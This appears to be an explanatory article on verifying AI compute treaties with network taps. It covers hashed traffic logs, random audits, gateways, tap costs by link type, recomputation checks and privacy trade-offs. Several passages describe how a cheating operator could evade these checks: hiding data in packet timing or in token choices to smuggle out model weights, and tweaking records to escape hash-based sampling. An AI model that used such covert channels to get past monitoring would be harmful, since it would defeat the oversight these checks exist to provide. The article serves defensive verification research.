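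Baker and colleagues treat taps as one of six largely independent layers of verification. The other five are security features built into the chips, physical sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. If one layer misses a violation, another may still catch it. Unlike built-in chip security, taps can be added to existing hardware, and their designers can put security ahead of speed. But taps observe the chips from outside, so Baker and colleagues think taps suit rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing wouldn't matter. A ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP is closer to that kind of rule than a ban on particular uses of a model.

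### The protocol

Cankaya describes four steps:

1. The prover declares how it uses its chips, including the code, data and models.
2. Taps under the verifier's control copy the traffic that enters and leaves the groups of chips.
3. Each tap records the time, the packet headers and a hash of the content, then signs the record and sends it to a log. The prover keeps the content itself.
4. Later, the verifier picks records from the log. The prover has to produce the matching content, and the verifier checks whether it fits the declaration.

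In the last step, a sealed computing cluster reruns the declared work on the sampled data. In the version that *If you can't trust then verify* describes, the cluster outputs only a signed message confirming that the exchange complied with the treaty and that the input reproduced the recorded hash.

The verifier doesn't need to open many records. If 1 percent of them are false and the verifier opens 300 at random, it has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false record, however many records the data center produces. A prover who keeps cheating at that rate has about a 0.2 percent chance of passing two such audits.

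### How a hash commits the prover

A hash function turns data of any length into a short number, in this case 256 bits. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing a single bit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the data from the hash, or to find other data that produces the same hash. So once the verifier has the hash, the prover can't replace the original data with a more innocent version. The verifier learns nothing about the content until the prover opens the record, unless it can guess the content.

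If a record is short, a verifier could work out its content from its hash by guessing. Chat services often send each token in its own message as soon as the model produces it. If a tap hashed each message separately and the rest of the message was predictable, the verifier could compute the hash for each of the 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* calculates that one specialized chip could try 5.2 × 10^20 inputs in a month, enough to recover any meaningful sequence of fewer than seven tokens. It suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message, or covering about 100 packets with each hash.

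The prover has to keep track of which answers went into each hash. In the paper's example, each hash covers 150 packets of one token each. One request produces 120 tokens and the next produces 70, so the first hash covers all of the first answer and 30 tokens of the second. If the verifier picks that hash, the prover has to supply both requests and both answers.

Storing the content is affordable. If 100,000 GPUs each generate 2,000 tokens per second, and every token has about 200 bytes of packaging around it, the prover would have to keep 1.26 million TB a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of such a data center. This estimate is pessimistic because nearly all of the stored data is the same packaging repeated for each token.

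### A gateway for outside traffic

A prover could hide messages in places that the hashes don't cover, such as the port numbers in packet headers or the exact timing of packets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* therefore proposes a gateway that records traffic, replaces the adjustable header fields with random numbers, and releases packets on a fixed schedule. To generate the random numbers, each party commits to a number, both reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. This prevents either party from choosing the random numbers and using them to send messages of its own.

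The prover also needs to know that the verifier's equipment sends out only hashes. An optical splitter on the outgoing line gives the prover a copy of everything the verifier receives. The prover can then recompute each hash from its own data, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

The gateway exists only as a design and a software simulation. The simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while a single 100 Gb/s link can carry about 2,500 times as much. The gateway's components are more mature. Other researchers have built devices that clean packet headers at 100 Gb/s, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of taps to record and timestamp trading traffic. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Ulyssean and Amodo Design have built prototype taps for AI verification.

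Taps on the outside links make it hard to get the results of secret training out of the building. That may be enough against a prover who wants to use the new model immediately, but a more patient prover could keep the weights inside until it leaves the agreement. These taps also don't stop the training itself. To catch that, the verifier needs taps on internal links or around each pod.

### The cost of taps on different links

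Cankaya estimates the cost of materials for taps in several parts of a data center. The figures exclude physical security and the cluster that runs the checks.

| Location | What the tap can see | How much it records | Cost as a share of the data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside links | Requests, answers and administrators' commands | Everything | Under 0.01% |
| Storage network | Models loaded, datasets read and checkpoints saved | Everything, as hashes | 0.3–0.5% |
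| Optical links between groups of chips | Gradients, activations and caches | Random samples | 0.2–1.5% |
| Copper links within a rack | Traffic among neighboring chips | Nothing without a supplier's help | No estimate |

Outside links are cheap to tap because they carry comparatively little data. Cankaya calculates that a group of 256 GPUs serving text sends about 96 MB/s, nearly all of it packaging rather than the text itself. For a site with 200,000 GPUs, he multiplies the resulting traffic by 100 as a safety margin. The taps would then cost $885,000, compared with about $9.3 billion for xAI's Colossus 1, a data center of that size.

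Internal links carry too much data to record in full. The connections from one group of 256 GPUs to the others can carry about 205 Tb/s. Cankaya would put a splitter on every fiber and have an optical switch pass one fiber at a time, chosen at random, to a processor. Recording 0.01 percent of the traffic would produce about 20 Gb/s. The prover can't predict which transfer the tap will capture, and a single set of gradients contains enough detail to identify the computation behind it. The equipment would cost about $25,000 per group, or 0.2 percent of the group's price. Tapping links deeper in the network costs more, partly because many short links use a type of fiber that doesn't carry enough light for a splitter, so the operator would have to replace the transceivers at each end.

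Copper is harder to tap than fiber. A splitter can divert 5 or 10 percent of the light in a fiber without any electronics on the live link. An electrical signal at these speeds can lose up to 45 decibels in transit, leaving about 1/30,000 of its power. A copper tap would therefore have to read the signal, correct it and send it on, which takes current devices about 60 nanoseconds. The manufacturer could instead build a monitoring output into its switch chips. Both options depend on a supplier's cooperation, and Cankaya expects that production could not begin for at least a year.

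Chip makers are connecting more and more chips with copper. Cankaya thinks one of Nvidia's planned racks of 576 chips could pre-train what counted as a frontier model in April 2026. The gradients exchanged during that training would never cross an optical fiber, so an optical tap would miss them.

Limited production of optical switches could also delay internal taps. Cankaya assumes 100 million H100 equivalents in 2027, for which internal taps would need about 390,000 switches. He cites a forecast that just over 50,000 will be produced in 2029. He therefore suggests starting with the outside links, adding storage taps within about a year, and extending the system to internal links over several years.

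### What recomputation can establish

Recorded requests and answers can show which model produced 10 GB of traffic, while a byte count can't, since any model could produce that much. The verifier reruns a sampled request with the declared weights and settings. If a different model wrote the answer, the recomputed tokens will soon differ from the recorded ones. The verifier can use this check to enforce a list of approved models. Software in the sealed cluster can also search the samples for forbidden uses. Cankaya considers the forbidden use of an approved model the hardest violation to detect.

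Recorded content would also help the verifier detect reinforcement learning, which a bandwidth cap barely slows, because the requests might show many attempts at the same problems. Taps on the storage network would record a hash of every model that a pod loads. The verifier could compare these hashes with the approved list and would notice if a new version arrived every few hours.

For training runs that the agreement permits, Baker and colleagues describe a similar check. The prover saves the model at intervals, and the verifier repeats the training between two neighboring saves. A dishonest prover might declare code that copies prepared weights into place, or join pieces of different runs, so the verifier must also inspect the code and look for sudden jumps in the weights.

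Confirming the declared work doesn't prove that the chips did nothing else. Scher and Thiergart explain that the prover would also have to show that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. If the verifier could account for 90 percent of a Llama pod's training capacity, the remaining tenth would need about six years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

This accounting is difficult because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory. A Llama pod that writes 8,000 tokens per second uses only about 5 percent of its rated arithmetic speed, and the verifier has to judge how much of the rest a prover could have used. In one option that Baker and colleagues describe, the verifier assumes that the prover ran its declared work about as efficiently as the best comparable systems. An honest but inefficient operator might then fail the test.

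### Answers that don't repeat exactly

The stored data has to match its hash bit for bit, which is easy if the prover has kept the data. Recomputing the answer is harder, because the same model can respond differently to the same request. Models usually choose among likely tokens at random, so the prover has to record the seeds of its random number generators. Chips also round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. The order can depend on the chip, the software and the number of requests processed together in a batch. In some sparse models, the other requests in the batch also affect which parts of the model process a token.

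Baker and colleagues list a remedy for each cause, such as replaying whole batches or using integer arithmetic, which gives the same sum in any order. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* notes that many fast inference systems already give identical results if the hardware, software and batch size stay the same. DeepSeek has also released software that gives the same results at any batch size, supposedly with little loss of speed.

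Rerunning the work on identical hardware can reveal the exact conditions that produced an output, but it requires the verifier to rely on the prover's own technology. In *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, Cankaya recalls his earlier solution, in which the verifier isolates a copy of the prover's system, monitors its connections with trusted taps, and runs a less exact check on its own device.

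If some variation remains, the prover can hide information in it. Where the verifier would accept either of two tokens, the prover's choice can encode one bit of a secret message. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that the prover could hide about 0.1 bits per token this way, out of a possible 17. For 200,000 GPUs that each write 2,000 tokens per second, this is 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in under three days. Opening more records wouldn't expose the message, because every record would pass the check.

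A hardware fault or a mistake in the checking software could also make a check fail, so a failed check doesn't prove cheating. Cankaya wants the parties to agree in advance on how to investigate failures. Otherwise a cheater could blame every discrepancy on a malfunction, or a series of false alarms could destroy the agreement.

### The checking cluster and users' data

The checks need access to the prover's weights and its users' requests, so both parties have to trust the cluster that runs them. Scher and Thiergart call this requirement "a tall order". Baker and colleagues propose that the verifier supply and operate the machines while the prover controls the space around them. The prover could then block wireless signals and stop anyone from carrying out a storage drive. If the verifier's chips differ from the prover's, the prover could convert its code to run on them. Emulating the original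 chips would be far too slow for large checks because it multiplies the computation required by about 10,000, according to an expert Baker and colleagues interviewed.

The prover gives up much more here than by reporting a byte count, because its weights have to enter a facility that the verifier helps run, even if the facility outputs only a short verdict.

Users lose some privacy too, because someone has to keep their requests. Some AI companies let customers opt out of data storage, and data protection law may also conflict with keeping the requests. Baker and colleagues suggest short storage periods, exemptions for small customers, or letting large customers keep their own records. The prover could also store only a random sample, as long as the verifier picks the sample from hashes it already has. If a fixed rule selected records by hash, the prover could keep a record out of the sample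 by making tiny changes to it until its hash no longer fit the rule.

### A cap on what the check misses

Volume still matters when a verifier can inspect content, because a prover who sends more data can hide more in it. A cap like Lucid Computing's limits the total without inspection, and a content check reduces the share the prover can misuse.

Suppose a cap lets each pod send 100 KB/s and recomputation explains 99 percent of that traffic. The prover can then send at most 1 KB/s of secret data from each pod. An unexplained share of 1 percent is plausible for text, since 0.1 bits out of 17 is about 0.6 percent. With the 10,000-fold saving that Scher and Thiergart allow for low-communication training, 1,000 pods could reach 10^24 FLOP in about 30 days at 100 KB/s each, but would need about eight years at 1 KB/s each. Sending a single compressed update for Llama 3.1 405B would take 94 days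 instead of 23 hours.

Incoming traffic is much harder to explain because users can write whatever they like. But joint training needs data to flow both ways, so limiting unexplained outgoing data is enough to slow it.

Checking content without capping traffic could leave more room for training than a cap alone would. If 1 percent of the 96 MB/s from Cankaya's group of 256 GPUs remained unexplained, the prover would have 960 KB/s to use, nearly eight times the 1 Mb/s cap. The actual figure should be lower because the verifier can predict most of the packaging. An operator under a tight cap would have to add the packaging outside the pod anyway.

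The two methods also make each other easier to use. Under the 1 Mb/s cap, the prover could store a year of a pod's outgoing traffic on one hard drive. Hashes make exceptions to the cap safer because they can show that a large incoming file is an approved model rather than new training results.

The hidden traffic still adds up across a building. If 1,000 pods can each conceal 1 KB/s, together they can send out Llama's 810 GB of weights in just over nine days. Lowering the cap enough to prevent this would also reduce service to users, so the verifier would have to bring the unexplained share of traffic far below 1 percent, most likely by requiring inference to be exactly reproducible.
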